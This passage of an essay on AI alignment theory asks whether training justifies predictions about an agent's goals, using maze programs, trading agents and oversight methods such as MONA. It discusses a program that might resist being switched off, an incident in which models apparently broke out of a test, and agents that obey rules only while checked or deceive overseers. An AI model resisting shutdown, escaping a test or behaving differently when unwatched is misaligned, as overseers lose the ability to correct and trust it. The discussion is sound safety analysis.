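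One reply is that a real program couldn't contain most functions of this kind. After 300 observations with two possible results each, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories, so a table listing them all would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A commenter on Shah's post used a similar argument to suggest that real intelligent systems must be goal-directed to some degree. But limits on size don't exclude systems without goals. Shah replied with the example of the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator and a motor.

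The modeller could start with every utility function that makes the highest-scoring behaviour optimal in the training mazes. This class includes the constant function, which would fit a program that reaches exits purely out of habit, so the class rules out nothing. If the modeller also requires every member to value reaching the exit in time above missing it, then every member has positive spread on any training menu where the agent's choice decides which happens. The class then rules out the losing actions on those menus, but we learn only that the program will keep doing what it learned to do.

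Now suppose the program has reached the exit and can either switch itself off or keep running. Here are three utility functions that would have earned the same scores in training:

| What the program values | Switch off or keep running? |
|---|---|
| Reaching the exit of the current maze in time | Indifferent |
| The number of exits it ever reaches in time | Keep running |
| Reaching the exit in time, then stopping | Switch off |

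The first function is flat on the new menu, so Hoagy's condition fails and the class permits both actions. Removing that function doesn't help, because the other two have positive spread but rank the actions differently. The training therefore doesn't justify a prediction about whether the program will resist being switched off. We would need to know how its goals extend beyond the mazes, or at least which of these functions training is more likely to produce.

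The Hugging Face incident narrows the possibilities a little. If the models understood what they were doing, they didn't value staying inside the test above everything they could gain by leaving. But the attack is consistent with a model that wanted either to do well on the test or to gain power for later use. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises how people have applied instrumental convergence to this incident, and suspects that the idea is too murky to have made any meaningful predictions about the real world. Specifying a class of utility functions and a menu of options would at least make such a prediction falsifiable.

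### Does decision theory show that strong AIs will have such utility functions?

A related discussion in 2026 concerned a common argument that useful AI systems will be dangerous. According to this argument, nobody will be able to exploit these systems, so they must maximise some utility function, and maximisers want unlimited resources and accept no restrictions on how they get them. One participant replied that the last step doesn't follow, because utility may depend on the agent's actions as well as on the state of the world.

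Suppose one trading program maximises only profit. We can define a second program that gets a utility of 1 for copying the first program's choice when that choice is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. The second program maximises expected utility, and it trades just as well as the first within the law. A utility function can also cover only a small part of the world. Chess programs choose legal moves far better than any person, but their options don't include hacking the computer they run on.

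The step from "nobody can exploit it" to "it maximises a utility function" is also open to doubt. Suppose an agent prefers an apple and a penny to an apple alone, but has no settled preference between a banana and either of them. It might swap the apple and the penny for a banana, then swap the banana for an apple, and end up a penny poorer. It can avoid this loss by remembering what it has given up and refusing any trade that would leave it with something worse. Yet no utility function represents its preferences, because the banana would need the same utility as the apple alone and as the apple with the penny, which would make the penny worth nothing to the agent.

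Both examples show that a strong AI could lack the kind of utility function people worry about, but they don't show that it will. The participant who gave the trading example thinks the real question is which kinds of AI are easier to train, which people will want to use, and which would win in competition. Results are often easier to grade than conduct. For instance, a trading firm knows its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

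On the other hand, customers don't want an assistant that might lose or misuse everything it has access to, so developers have a commercial reason to train restraint. One method is to train an unrestricted agent first, and then train a second agent to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost of training. In another method, called MONA, the agent gets only the immediate reward for an action and an overseer's judgement of the action itself, with no reward for its later results.

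These methods would justify different classes than training on outcomes alone would. If an overseer marks down illegal trades even when they make money, an agent that maximises only profit no longer gets the best score, so a modeller has a reason to leave its utility function out of the class. But the maze problem remains. If the overseer catches every illegal trade, a program whose utility function penalises breaking the law will score the same as one whose function penalises getting caught, though the two will behave differently once nobody is checking.

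The same participant admits that this gets harder as AI systems become more capable. An overseer may be unable to tell when a very advanced system is being deceptive, and companies racing each other may not want to pay for a second round of training. AI systems that design their successors might also drop restrictions that they don't regard as part of their own goals. People also feel the difference between restrictions and their own goals. Needing a colleague's permission can be irritating, while most people want to be kind to their partner anyway. The participant thinks behavioural tests are good enough to check for this difference in today's language models, but that for much more advanced systems we would need to understand what is happening inside them.
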